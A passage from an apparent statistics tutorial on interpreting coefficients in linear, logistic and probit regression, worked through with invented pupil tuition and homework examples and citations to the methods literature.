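For tuition, the slope of x1 on x2 is 2/2 = 1, so homework predicts tuition of (−1, 0, 0, 1) and the residual is r = (0, −1, 1, 0). The slope of y on r is (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2. Pupils 1 and 4 have zero residuals, so their scores do not affect this slope. It comes from comparing pupils 2 and 3, who did the same homework. Pupil 3 had two more hours of tuition and scored 4 marks more.

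The proof takes a few lines. Write the fitted regression as

y = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + bkxk + e

where e holds the errors, and take the inner product of both sides with r. Since r is a least-squares residual, it is perpendicular to the column of ones and to x2, …, xk, and those terms vanish. So does r · e, because r is itself a combination of the features and e is perpendicular to all of them. This leaves r · y = b1 (r · x1). Finally, x1 is the sum of r and a prediction built from the other features, which is perpendicular to r, so r · x1 = r · r. Hence

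b1 = (r · y)/(r · r)

which is the slope of y on r.

Ding notes in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) that removing the other features from x1 is crucial, while removing them from y is optional. For the pupils, regressing y on homework leaves residuals of (0.5, −2.5, 1.5, 0.5). Regressing these residuals on r again gives a slope of 2, but regressing them on the original x1 gives a slope of only 1. Removing homework from y as well as x1 has the advantage of leaving the same errors as the full regression.

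Udny Yule published a version of the theorem in 1907. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved it for economists in 1933, showing that removing a time trend from the data before a regression gives the same coefficient as including time as a feature. Michael Lovell extended their result to any set of features in 1963. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020), also by Ding, stresses that the theorem is linear algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose.

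### Leaving a feature out

The gap between 2.5 and 2 follows from another piece of algebra. The slope of homework on tuition is 2/4 = 0.5, so x2 = 0.5x1 + u, where u is perpendicular to x1. Substituting this into the full regression gives

y = 2x1 + 1 × (0.5x1 + u) + e = 2.5x1 + (u + e)

Both u and e are perpendicular to x1, so this is the least-squares fit of y on x1 alone. In general, when one leaves out x2,

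slope without x2 = partial coefficient of x1 + partial coefficient of x2 × slope of x2 on x1

or 2.5 = 2 + 1 × 0.5. Pupils with an extra hour of tuition also do half an hour more homework on average, and the regression without homework credits tuition with the half mark that goes with it. The formula works the other way round as well. The slope of marks on homework alone is 3, which equals 1 + 2 × 1.

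Economists call this the omitted-variable bias formula, and statisticians call it Cochran's formula. The slopes 2 and 2.5 answer different questions, so 2.5 is not wrong, despite the word "bias". A teacher who knows only how much tuition a pupil has should use 2.5 to predict the mark, because pupils with more tuition tend to do more homework. A later section discusses whether either number measures the causal effect of tuition. The two slopes are equal if x2 has a partial coefficient of zero or if the features are uncorrelated, meaning that their arrows are perpendicular after each is centred on its average. In the example, the arrows for tuition and homework are at 45 degrees.

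### What "holding the others fixed" claims

"One more hour of tuition adds 2 marks with homework held fixed" is true of the fitted function by definition, because we can change x1 in the formula and leave x2 alone. But people usually mean something stronger, that among pupils who do equal homework, those with one more hour of tuition score 2 marks higher on average. This is a claim about the data, which the algebra does not guarantee.

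Pupils 1 and 2 have the same tuition and differ by an hour of homework, but their marks are equal. Pupils 3 and 4 also have the same tuition as each other and differ by an hour of homework, but their marks differ by 2. The homework coefficient is 1, the average of 0 and 2, so it describes neither pair.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, works out when a coefficient is at least an average of this kind. If the average of x1 at given values of the other features is a linear function of those values, the coefficient of x1 is a weighted average of its slopes at fixed values of the others, however curved the true relation is. The weights are never negative, and they are largest where x1 varies most with the other features held fixed. Among pupils with the same amount of homework, tuition varies only between the two with average homework, so they receive all the weight.

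When the condition fails, the coefficient may not be an average of the slopes within groups. Suppose six people report how often they saw a doctor last year and how many times they had flu. Two are children, with 1 and 3 visits, two are adults, with 0 and 2, and two are pensioners, with 1 and 3. The children and pensioners each had flu once and the adults never did. Both people in each age group had flu equally often, so the slope of flu on visits is zero within every group. Yet a regression of flu on visits and age group, coded −1, 0 and 1, gives visits a coefficient of 0.18.

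The cause is that average visits by age group are 2, 1 and 2, which do not lie on a straight line, while the model can only adjust for age along one. The best line is flat at 5/3, and it misses the group averages by 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. By Kunievsky's formula the coefficient is

(within-group covariance of visits and flu + covariance of the misses and flu) / (within-group variance of visits + variance of the misses)

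which here is (0 + 2/9)/(1 + 2/9) = 2/11, or 0.18. The misses also enlarge the denominator, so they would have shrunk a genuine effect of visits. Giving each age group its own indicator removes the problem and brings the coefficient to zero. A truly linear outcome would remove it too, but analysts rarely know that in advance, and Kunievsky advises them to pay more attention to how the feature of interest depends on the other features than to how those features affect the outcome.

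*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes a coefficient in the general case more carefully, as the average ratio of differences in y to differences in x1, "linearly adjusted for all other regressors". This is less vivid than the usual "at constant levels of the others", but only the more careful wording is accurate for the flu example.

Sometimes the data cannot contain two examples that differ in one feature and match in all the others. One of Ding's regressions predicts the aid a country receives from features that include the logarithm of its population and the square of that logarithm. If two countries have different positive values of the logarithm, they also have different values of its square. Ding also warns against taking "other conditions remaining the same" too seriously, but for a more general reason. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem is only algebra, and applying it does not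 hold a feature constant in the way an experimenter sometimes can.

*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, contains a less obvious case. It predicts the wages of 534 American workers surveyed in 1985 from education, experience, age and other features. The five workers it lists all satisfy experience = age − education − 6, which would hold if everyone started school at six and began work right after finishing. The averages over all 534 workers fit the same rule to within 0.01 years. Two workers who follow the rule and have the same education and experience must also be the same age.

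The model still has a coefficient for each feature: 0.0547 for education, 0.0350 for experience and −0.0309 for age. They apply to the base-10 logarithm of the wage, although the tutorial labels them in dollars per hour, so 0.0547 multiplies the wage by 10^0.0547 = 1.134. What an extra year of education is worth depends on what one allows to change with it:

| Comparison | Change in log10 wage | Change in predicted wage |
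|---|---|---|
| One more year of education, same age and experience | 0.0547 | +13.4% |
| One more year of education, same experience, one year older | 0.0547 − 0.0309 | +5.6% |
| One more year of education, same age, one year less experience | 0.0547 − 0.0350 | +4.6% |

Only the first row is a coefficient in the model, and it is the one comparison that cannot be made among workers who follow the rule. A person deciding whether to stay in education would need the other two.

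### Changing the features without changing the predictions

Rescaling a feature changes its coefficient but not the other coefficients or the fitted values. If we multiply x by a nonzero constant c and divide its coefficient b by c, the term (b/c) × (cx) still equals bx. In data space, the feature's arrow stays on the same line, so the span of the features and the projection onto it don't change.

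The same reasoning covers any reversible mixing of the features. Let s = x1 + x2 be total hours of study, and use s and x1 in place of x2 and x1. Then

2x1 + x2 = 1s + 1x1

Every prediction is the same, but the coefficient of tuition has dropped from 2 to 1. When homework is fixed, an extra hour of tuition is additional study. When the total is fixed, it replaces an hour of homework, so the gain is 2 − 1 = 1 mark. The coefficient of tuition therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which other features are in the model.

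### Units and comparisons of size

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, use the effect of units to argue that linear models are not interpretable in general. Their example diagnoses cancer when

0.3 × tumour size + 0.4 × shape measure + 0.5 × percentage growth

exceeds 10, with size in square millimetres. The weights seem to make size less important than growth. In square centimetres, however, the weight of size is 30, and the order reverses. They also object to the sum itself, which adds quantities as unlike as size and shape and in their view has no physical meaning. They ask whether a doctor would accept a cancer diagnosis on such a basis, and allow that linear models can be interpretable when all the features measure the same property, such as the brightness of pixels.

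A regression can combine features with different units because it adds terms, each a coefficient times a feature, and the terms share a unit. Cressie (2021), in *A few statistical principles for data science*, points out that a coefficient has the units of the outcome divided by the units of its feature. In the pupils' model, multiplying 2 marks per hour by hours gives marks. A grocery bill adds apples and milk in the same way, because a price per kilo and a price per litre turn both into money. Cressie warns that even a supposed scientific constant may be a regression coefficient, whose value changes with the units.

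This answers the objection about adding, at least when the outcome has a natural unit such as marks or dollars. The tumour score has no such unit. Its points have meaning only relative to the threshold of 10, so a doctor may reasonably want to know what a point stands for. The objection about ranking is correct. A raw coefficient shows how much the prediction changes per unit of a feature, and the choice of unit has nothing to do with the feature's importance. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) calls comparing a small increase in experience with a change from male to female "nonsensical" because the units are completely different.

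The usual remedy is to standardise, which means measuring each feature in standard deviations from its average. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely values spread. This multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature, and many analysts also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome. The effect on the wage model is large:

| Feature | Coefficient (log10 wage) | Standard deviation | Product |
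|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member (1 or 0) | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Education | 0.055 | 2.6 years | 0.143 |
| Age | −0.031 | 11.7 years | −0.362 |
| Experience | 0.035 | 12.4 years | 0.433 |

Union membership has the largest raw coefficient of the four, but the smallest product of coefficient and standard deviation. Comparing coefficients after such scaling is less safe than the scikit-learn tutorial suggests when it concludes that "we can safely compare" them. A standard deviation of age is almost twelve years, and hardly any worker in the survey could be twelve years older than another with the same education and experience. The two largest products both describe changes that are rare in the data.

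Standardising has other drawbacks. *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), a study of doctoral students, describes it as trading a simple reading in the original units for knowledge of which features matter most. *Percentage Coefficient (bp)* (2024) argues that nothing justifies treating one feature's standard deviation as equivalent to another's. In the pupils' data, both features are already in hours. The standard deviation is 1 hour for tuition and 0.71 hours for homework, so comparing standardised coefficients sets an hour of tuition against 42 minutes of homework. The raw coefficients, 2 and 1 marks per hour, are the better comparison here.

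With a single feature, the standardised slope is the correlation between feature and outcome. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) shows that, with several features, the standardised coefficients equal the correlations only when the features are uncorrelated, and that otherwise their squares do not add up to the share of variation that the model explains. For tuition and homework, the correlations with marks are 0.96 and 0.82, while the standardised coefficients are 0.77 and 0.27. The squares of these coefficients add up to 0.67, but the model explains 0.96 of the variation. The remaining 0.29 comes from the two features rising together, and the regression has no rule for dividing it between them.

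### The intercept and the choice of origin

As with the Portuguese grades earlier, moving the zero point of a feature changes the intercept but no prediction. It also leaves the slopes alone, at least in models without interactions. Ding fits a line to Francis Galton's nineteenth-century records of family heights, with the result

child's height = 22.64 + 0.637 × parents' average height

in inches. The intercept is the predicted height of a child whose parents are zero inches tall. If one instead measures the parents' height from 69 inches, the intercept becomes 66.6 inches, the predicted height of a child of 69-inch parents.

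This freedom to choose the origin depends on having an intercept in the model. Suppose the pupils' averages were 2 hours of tuition, 3 hours of homework and a mark of 50. In these raw units the plane is 43 + 2x1 + x2, with the same slopes as before. Without an intercept, the plane has to pass through zero marks at zero hours, and least squares gives −2.1 for tuition and 17.4 for homework. The column of ones is an arrow like any other, so leaving it out changes the remaining coefficients just as leaving out a feature does. Before interpreting the coefficients of a model without an intercept, a reader should check that a prediction of zero makes sense when every feature is zero.

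## Logistic and probit regression as a boundary with a direction and a steepness

In linear regression, inputs with the same prediction lie on parallel contour lines, and the coefficient vector is perpendicular to them. Logistic and probit regression have the same kind of contours because they use the same kind of linear predictor. The link function only determines the probability on each contour. The decision boundary is the contour where the linear predictor is zero and the probability is 0.5.

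The example in this section is an invented logistic regression that predicts whether a pupil passes an exam. The features are weekly hours of tuition, x1, and of homework, x2, this time in raw hours:

z = −3 + 0.8x1 + 0.6x2

A pupil with 3 hours of tuition and 2 of homework has z = 0.6 and a probability of passing of 0.646.

### Direction and distance

The boundary is the line 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 = 3, which runs from 3.75 hours of tuition and no homework to 5 hours of homework and no tuition. The coefficient vector w = (0.8, 0.6) is perpendicular to this line and points towards the pupils who are likely to pass. Its length is |w| = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.

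The shortest route from the boundary to any pupil runs along w. A step of length d in that direction adds 0.8d/|w| hours of tuition and 0.6d/|w| of homework, so it raises z by (0.8² + 0.6²)d/|w|, which is |w|d. Since z is zero on the boundary,

signed distance to the boundary = z/|w|

The same formula holds for any number of features, and Duke University's notes give the derivation. The distance is positive on the side that w points to and negative on the other. For the pupil at (3, 2) it is 0.6 hours, and the nearest point on the boundary is (2.52, 1.64).

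The intercept shifts the boundary without turning it. The distance from the origin to the boundary is |b0|/|w|, here 3 hours. If a harder exam lowered the intercept to −4, the boundary would move to 4 hours from the origin and stay parallel to the old one. The pupil at (3, 2) would then be 0.4 hours on the failing side, with a 0.401 probability of passing.

The distance depends on the units of the features, just as the direction of steepest ascent does in linear regression. If homework were measured in minutes, the same pupil's distance would be 0.75, in no particular unit. When the features have different units, the linear predictor and the probability are therefore safer to report.

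A yes-or-no feature gives the model two parallel boundaries, one for each value. Agresti, Tarantola and Varriale (2023), in *Simple Ways to Interpret Effects in Modeling Binary Data*, fit a logistic regression to 173 nesting female horseshoe crabs. It predicts whether a crab attracts any satellites, which are extra males that gather around a nesting pair:

z = −11.68 + 0.478 × shell width in cm − 1.30 × dark colour

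The probability reaches 0.5 at a width of 24.4 cm for a lighter crab and 27.1 cm for a dark one. The 2.7 cm gap is the colour coefficient divided by the width coefficient, and it is larger than the standard deviation of width in the sample, 2.1 cm.

### Steepness

Doubling all three parameters of the exam model gives z = −6 + 1.6x1 + 1.2x2. This is zero at the same points as before, so the boundary has not moved. The length of w is now 2 and the pupil at (3, 2) has z = 1.2, so the pupil is still 1.2/2 = 0.6 from the boundary. But the probability has risen from 0.646 to 0.769.

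In logistic regression, p = sigmoid(|w| × distance), so the length of w sets how fast the probability changes across the boundary. Probit regression is the same, with Φ in place of the sigmoid. The table shows the effect of multiplying all three parameters by 1, 2 and 10. The last column gives the width of the band where the predicted probability is fairly close to 0.5.

| Length of w | p at (3, 2) | p at (2, 1) | Hours between the lines p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 |
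|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.310 | 4.39 |
| 2 | 0.769 | 0.168 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.0003 | 0.44 |

Doubling the length moves every probability contour except the one for 0.5. Suppose the school offers extra help to every pupil whose probability of passing is below 0.8. The contour for 0.8 is 1.39 hours beyond the boundary when the length is 1, and 0.69 hours beyond it when the length is 2. A pupil with 4 hours of tuition and 1.5 of homework has a probability of 0.750 under the original model and would get help, but has a probability of 0.900 under the doubled one and would not. Two models with the same boundary can therefore lead to different decisions.

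A single coefficient depends on both direction and steepness. If it rises from 0.8 to 1.6, the boundary may have turned or the probabilities may have become more extreme, and the other coefficients are needed to tell which. Ratios of coefficients depend only on direction, so in both versions of the exam model an hour of tuition is worth 0.8/0.6 hours of homework, or an hour and twenty minutes.

With homework fixed, the probability of passing is an S-shaped curve in tuition. The probability reaches 0.5 at 2.25 hours of tuition for a pupil who does 2 hours of homework, and at 0.75 hours for one who does 4. The two curves have the same shape, but the second is shifted 1.5 hours to the left. The textbook chapter *Binary Outcomes* uses such shifted curves to explain why the effect of one feature on the probability depends on the others, even though the model has no interaction term. Extra homework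 shifts the curve, so a pupil with the same tuition is on a flatter or steeper part of it.

### Odds ratios and z-scores

One more hour of tuition takes the pupil at (3, 2) to z = 1.4 and a probability of 0.802. The odds rise from 1.82 to 4.06, a factor of 2.23, which is e^0.8. A change of δ hours multiplies the odds by e^(0.8δ) from any starting point, so half an hour multiplies them by 1.49 and two hours by 4.95.

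For a feature with several categories, the odds ratio compares each category with a reference category. Molnar's chapter *Logistic Regression* predicts whether a Chinstrap penguin is female from its measurements and one of three weight classes. Compared with the lightest penguins, and with the other features equal, the odds of being female are 1.92 times as high for regular penguins and 0.43 times as high for the heaviest. Both estimates are imprecise. The 1.92 comes from a coefficient of 0.65 with a standard error of 1.25, so an approximate 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.17 to 22.

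Odds ratios above and below 1 are on different scales. A factor of 0.1 is a stronger effect than a factor of 2, because its inverse is 10. The same factor can also mean very different changes in probability, as these figures from *Binary Outcomes* show for a doubling of the odds:

| Odds before | Probability before | Probability after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
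| 1 to 10 | 0.091 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.043 |

When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities, and Agresti and colleagues find that many people read it that way even when the outcome is common. They pass on a rough correction for probabilities above 0.2, which is to take the square root of the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 9 then means a probability about three times as high. The correction is exact when the two probabilities are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, such as 0.25 and 0.75. It works badly for the pupil at (3, 2), where the odds ratio is 2.23. The correction gives 1.49, but the probability rises only by a factor of 1.24.

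In a probit model, the linear predictor is a z-score, a position on the standard bell curve, and a coefficient is how many standard deviations one unit of the feature shifts it. If the exam model were a probit with the same parameters, the pupil at (3, 2) would have a z-score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.726. A fourth hour of tuition would raise these to 1.4 and 0.919, and a fifth to 2.2 and 0.986. The steps are equal only on the z-score scale. The boundary and all the distances are the same as in the logistic version.

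### A hidden score that crosses a threshold

A z-score for a yes-or-no outcome is easier to picture if each pupil has a hidden score, which might be called readiness. It consists of the linear predictor plus an error e for everything the features leave out:

readiness = −3 + 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 + e

The pupil passes if readiness is above zero, which happens when e is greater than −z. If the distribution of e is symmetric around zero, e is as likely to be greater than −z as it is to be less than z, so the probability of passing is the share of the distribution below z. If e follows a standard bell curve, this share is Φ(z) and the model is a probit. If e follows the standard logistic distribution, the share is sigmoid(z) and the model is logistic.

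The example in *Binary Outcomes* is whether a married woman has a job. One employed woman may be close to leaving work and another firmly settled in it, but the data record both as 1. According to the chapter, some researchers consider a hidden variable inappropriate for most outcomes, while others accept it for all of them. Researchers can use the models without settling this, because the models can also be derived directly from the link function. A threshold is natural for the organisms that Bliss studied, each with its own tolerance, but a hidden propensity makes little sense for an outcome such as being female.

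Nobody observes readiness, so it has no natural unit. If we multiplied its intercept, coefficients and error by ten, the same pupils would pass. Modellers set the unit by fixing the standard deviation of the error at 1 in the probit model and at π/√3, about 1.81, in the logistic model, where that value keeps the formula for the sigmoid simple. A coefficient therefore measures a feature's effect relative to the unexplained scatter, and it can change when the scatter does, which complicates comparisons between models. Doubling all the parameters of the exam model amounts to halving the scatter, which is why the probabilities became more extreme.

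The two conventions explain why logit coefficients are larger than probit coefficients for the same data. Matching the standard deviations of the errors gives a ratio of logit to probit coefficients of 1.81. Matching the slopes of the two probability curves at the boundary, which are 0.25|w| for the logistic model and 0.399|w| for the probit, gives 0.399/0.25, or about 1.6. The econometrician Takeshi Amemiya proposed the same ratio in 1981 for bringing the curves as close together as possible. *Binary Outcomes* puts the closest match at about 1.7.

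The chapter fits a logistic and a probit model to 1976 data on 753 married American women. For six of the seven features, the logit coefficient is between 1.65 and 1.68 times the probit one. For the seventh, whether the husband attended college, the ratio is 1.95, and this feature's coefficient is the least certain. Dividing the exam model's parameters by 1.7 gives a probit model with probabilities of 0.638 at (3, 2) and 0.795 at (4, 2), compared with 0.646 and 0.802 for the logistic model.

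Agresti and colleagues also use the hidden score to describe a difference between groups. They calculate the probability that a random member of one group has a higher score than a random member of the other, when their other features are equal. This is Φ(b/√2) for a probit coefficient b and roughly sigmoid(b/√2) for a logistic one. In a logistic model of employment fitted to records of 27,775 people over 65 in Tuscany, the coefficient for being a woman is −1.32. If a woman and a man with the same other features were picked at random, the woman would therefore have the higher propensity to work about 28 per cent of the time. This figure is meaningful only if such a propensity exists, which Agresti and colleagues call debatable.

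### Changes in probability

Most readers would rather know how much the probability changes. The slope of the sigmoid at any point is p(1 − p), so for a small change in a feature with coefficient b,

marginal effect = b × p(1 − p)

At 3 hours of tuition and 2 hours of homework, the marginal effect of tuition is 0.8 × 0.646 × 0.354 = 0.183 per hour. A full extra hour adds less, 0.802 − 0.646 = 0.157, because the curve flattens as the probability rises above 0.5. For a pupil with no tuition or homework, the marginal effect is 0.036, but an hour of tuition raises the probability by more, 0.052, from 0.047 to 0.100. A step centred on the starting point is usually closer to the marginal effect. For example, going from 2.5 to 3.5 hours of tuition with 2 hours of homework adds 0.181.

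The product p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, its value at p = 0.5, so neither the marginal effect nor the gain from a whole extra unit can exceed b/4. For tuition the limit is 0.2. This divide-by-four rule needs only the coefficient, but it can greatly overstate the effect when most cases are far from the boundary. In UCLA's model of the honours class, the limit for one more point in mathematics is 0.1563/4, or 3.9 percentage points, while the actual gains given earlier were 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points. For probit models the limit is b/√(2π), or about b/2.5.

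To summarise a feature's effect in one number, one can take the marginal effect for an average case or average the marginal effects of all cases. The two can differ a lot. Suppose the school has three pupils, at (0, 0), (3, 2) and (6, 4). Their marginal effects for tuition are 0.036, 0.183 and 0.012, which average 0.077, but the average pupil is at (3, 2), where the effect is 0.183. The two summaries are closer in the data on married women, where the effect of another young child on the probability of having a job averages −0.300 over all the wives and is −0.342 for the average wife. An average case may also be impossible. In these data 28 per cent of the wives attended college, so the average wife has a value of 0.28 on a yes-or-no feature.

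For yes-or-no features, it is better to compute each case's probability with the feature set to 1 and then to 0, and average the differences. In the crab data, dark colour lowers the probability of satellites by 0.261 on average. An extra centimetre of width raises it by 0.087, while the divide-by-four rule gives a limit of 0.120. Agresti and colleagues prefer the name "partial effect" because the calculation holds the other features fixed, whereas "marginal" elsewhere in statistics means ignoring them.

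For one extra hour of tuition, the readings compare as follows:

| Reading | Value | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds | +0.8 | the coefficient |
| Odds ratio | × 2.23 | the coefficient |
| Largest possible gain in probability | 0.200 | the coefficient |
| Marginal effect at (3, 2) | 0.183 | all the parameters and the pupil |
| Gain from a full hour at (3, 2) | 0.157 | all the parameters and the pupil |
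| Average marginal effect | 0.077 | all the parameters and all the pupils |

The average marginal effect is easy to understand, but it depends on the population as well as the model. If another school used the same equation and its pupils were close to the boundary, its average could be near 0.2. The odds ratio would be the same in both schools, although few people find odds intuitive.

*Binary Outcomes* recommends reporting the change in probability over a stated step, such as one more child, and using tables of predicted probabilities where the curve bends. For women without a college education who are average in other respects, its probit model gives a probability of having a job of 0.61 with no young children, 0.27 with one, 0.07 with two and 0.01 with three. A straight line fitted to the same data subtracts 0.295 for every child, so four children would lower the probability by 1.18,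 which is impossible.

This extra work gains little where probabilities stay in the middle range. Agresti and colleagues also analysed 72,225 Tuscans under 65, among whom the share in work ranged from about 20 to 75 per cent across groups. In a straight-line model, women's probability of being employed was 0.139 below men's, and the average effect from the logistic model was 0.141. Ratios were more natural among the people over 65, few of whom worked. In a model of the log of the probability, women's probability was 0.29 times men's, close to the odds ratio of 0.27 from the logistic model.

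### Two normal classes

In some cases one can work out the logistic weights from a description of the two classes, without fitting anything. Suppose the pupils who pass and those who fail both have bell-shaped distributions of a single feature x, with averages m1 and m0 and the same variance s². By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of passing at x are the log-odds of passing overall plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves at x. That logarithm is

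((x − m0)² − (x − m1)²)/(2s²) = ((m1 − m0)/s²)x − (m1² − m0²)/(2s²)

The x² terms cancel because the variances are equal, so the log-odds are linear in x with slope (m1 − m0)/s², and the model is exactly a logistic regression.

With several features, the covariance matrix Σ takes the place of s². It lists the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. The squared terms cancel again if both classes have the same Σ, and what remains is

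w = Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

where μ1 and μ0 are the vectors of averages. Equivalently, w is the vector for which Σw equals the difference of the averages.

Suppose the pupils who pass have on average 2.8 hours of tuition and 2.5 of homework, and those who fail have 1.7 and 1.5. In both groups, each feature has a standard deviation of 1 hour and the correlation between them is 0.5. The differences of the averages are 1.1 and 1.0, so the weights must satisfy

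w1 + 0.5w2 = 1.1

0.5w1 + w2 = 1.0

The solution is w = (0.8, 0.6). If half the pupils pass, the point midway between the averages, (2.25, 2), lies on the boundary, so the intercept is −(0.8 × 2.25 + 0.6 × 2) = −3. These two groups produce the exam model exactly. Without the correlation, the weights would be 1.1 and 1.0. The actual weights are smaller because pupils with more tuition also do more homework, so the gaps in the two features partly overlap, and the formula counts the overlap only once. The direction of w therefore usually differs from that of the line between the two averages.

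If only a quarter of the pupils passed and the two distributions stayed the same, the intercept would change by ln(1/3), to −4.10, and w would stay the same. This is useful in medical case-control studies, where researchers choose the numbers of sick and healthy people, which distorts the overall odds. In a logistic model this changes only the intercept, even if the features are not normal, while in a probit model it changes the form of the curve. *Binary Outcomes* therefore says that such studies require the logistic model.

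If the covariances differ, the squared terms remain and the boundary is curved. Quadratic discriminant analysis handles this case. In *Linear Classification*, Farnoud compares it with linear classifiers on simulated data and finds that it does better when the covariances differ. He adds that a linear method with x1², x2² and x1x2 as extra features would do about as well. But the weights on these features, like the weight on the squared term in Ding's aid regression, have no simple interpretation.

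The textbook chapter *Linear Methods for Classification* notes that linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression have log-odds of the same linear form. Linear discriminant analysis estimates the averages and the covariance and applies the formula above, whereas logistic regression fits the weights directly, without assuming that the features are normal. Assuming normal features within each class gives a logistic model, while assuming a normal error in the hidden score gives a probit model.

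### Perfect separation

When the classes move further apart, w grows longer. If a line separates all the passes in a data set from all the fails, no finite w maximizes the likelihood. For example, suppose the data set has only two pupils, one at (3, 2) who passed and one at (2, 1) who failed. Under the original exam model, these outcomes have probabilities 0.646 and 0.690, so the likelihood is 0.45. Doubling the parameters raises it to 0.64, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.997. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as the parameters grow, but never reaches it.

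Software still returns parameter values, which depend on the fitting method. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separable data, the length of w grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point.

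This happens because, in logistic regression, each point contributes to a step in proportion to its remaining error, which shrinks exponentially with |w| × distance. The pupils at (3, 2) and (2, 1) are 0.6 and 0.8 hours from the boundary. When the length of w is 20, their errors are about e^−12 and e^−16, so the nearer pupil has about 55 times as much weight in the step. The boundary moves away from the nearest points until no turn or shift would widen the margin. For these two pupils, the line x1 + x2 = 4 has the widest margin, 0.71 hours from each.

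The gap between the direction of w and its final direction closes only as fast as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that w gets roughly to its final direction much sooner, while its length is still growing slowly. The proof covers a simplified loss with the same exponential tail as the logistic loss, and the guarantee is loose. If the features are scaled so that no point is further than 1 from the origin and the margin is 0.25, it allows an angle of about 60 degrees between w and its final direction.

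Soudry and colleagues add a warning about the intercept, which programs often treat as the weight of a column of ones. Gradient descent then finds the widest margin in a space with one more dimension, which favours boundaries close to the origin. For the two pupils in raw hours, it ends at the line −x1 + 7x2 = 8. This line separates them by a margin of only 0.42 hours and gives tuition a negative weight, although the pupil who passed had more tuition. If we measure both features from the midpoint between the pupils, the same algorithm finds x1 + x2 = 4, and both weights are positive. In ordinary regression, moving the zero point changes only the intercept.

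The result also depends on the algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, lead to other directions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the limit direction for the probit loss is again the one with the widest margin, provided that the loss goes to zero and the weights and gradients each settle on a direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the widest-margin solution to the shortest coefficient vector in linear regression, the usual choice when many vectors fit equally well. Unlike the widest-margin solution, that vector has a definite size as well as a direction. On separable data, a logistic model's steepness, odds ratios and probabilities depend on how long it was trained.

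Separation can also be partial. *Binary Outcomes* gives four observations with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and a yes-or-no feature with values 1, 0, 1, 1. The three cases with the feature include both outcomes, and their fitted probability is 2/3. The only case without it has outcome 0, so its fitted probability approaches 0 and the coefficient is infinite. Adding a fifth observation with outcome 1 and the feature absent makes the coefficient finite.

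Molnar suggests handling separation by penalizing large weights or placing a prior distribution on them. Either gives finite coefficients, but the length of w then depends on how strong a penalty or prior the analyst chose. For a feature that separates the classes, an odds ratio of 50 from such a model may depend as much on the penalty or prior as on the data.

Classes can be perfectly separable even when no feature is useful. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) shows that, in logistic regression with normally distributed features and in the limit of large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate stops existing once the number of features per observation passes a sharp threshold. The threshold depends on the intercept and the overall size of the true coefficients. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the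 result to many other models of yes-or-no outcomes and to a wider family of feature distributions. If the features are unrelated to the outcome and both outcomes are equally common, the threshold is one feature for every two observations. With 300 observations and 200 irrelevant features, a hyperplane will almost always separate the classes perfectly, and at least one coefficient will be infinite.

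## Why logit and probit coefficients change scale from model to model

A logit or probit coefficient gives a feature's effect relative to the unexplained scatter in the hidden score. That scatter depends on which features the model includes and who is in the data. A coefficient can therefore change from one model to the next even when the feature's effect on the score stays the same.

### What the data determine

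Rescaling the whole hidden score changes nobody's result, so the data determine only the ratio b/σ, where b is a feature's effect on the score and σ is the size of the scatter relative to its conventional value. Norton and Dowd (2018) therefore write the odds ratio as e^(b/σ) in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, while most textbooks write e^b.

Adding a feature that helps predict the outcome reduces the unexplained variation. This lowers σ and enlarges all the other coefficients, even if the new feature is unrelated to the other features. In linear regression, by the omitted-variable formula, adding an uncorrelated feature does not change the other slopes.

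For probit regression the size of the change is exact. Suppose we leave out a feature that is normally distributed with variance v, has coefficient g and is independent of the other features. Its contribution to the score now joins the error. The sum of two independent normal variables is also normal, with variance 1 + g²v, so the smaller model is still a probit. Bringing its error back to the conventional standard deviation of 1 means dividing every remaining coefficient by the same number:

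coefficient without the feature = b/√(1 + g²v)

If the exam model is a probit, z = −3 + 0.8x1 + 0.6x2, and homework is independent of tuition, with a mean of 2 hours and a variance of 1, then leaving homework out changes the coefficient of tuition from 0.8 to 0.8/√1.36 = 0.686. The smaller model gives a pupil with 3 hours of tuition a 0.697 probability of passing, whereas the full model gives 0.726 if that pupil also does 2 hours of homework. Both figures are correct, because the first is an average over pupils who do different amounts of homework.

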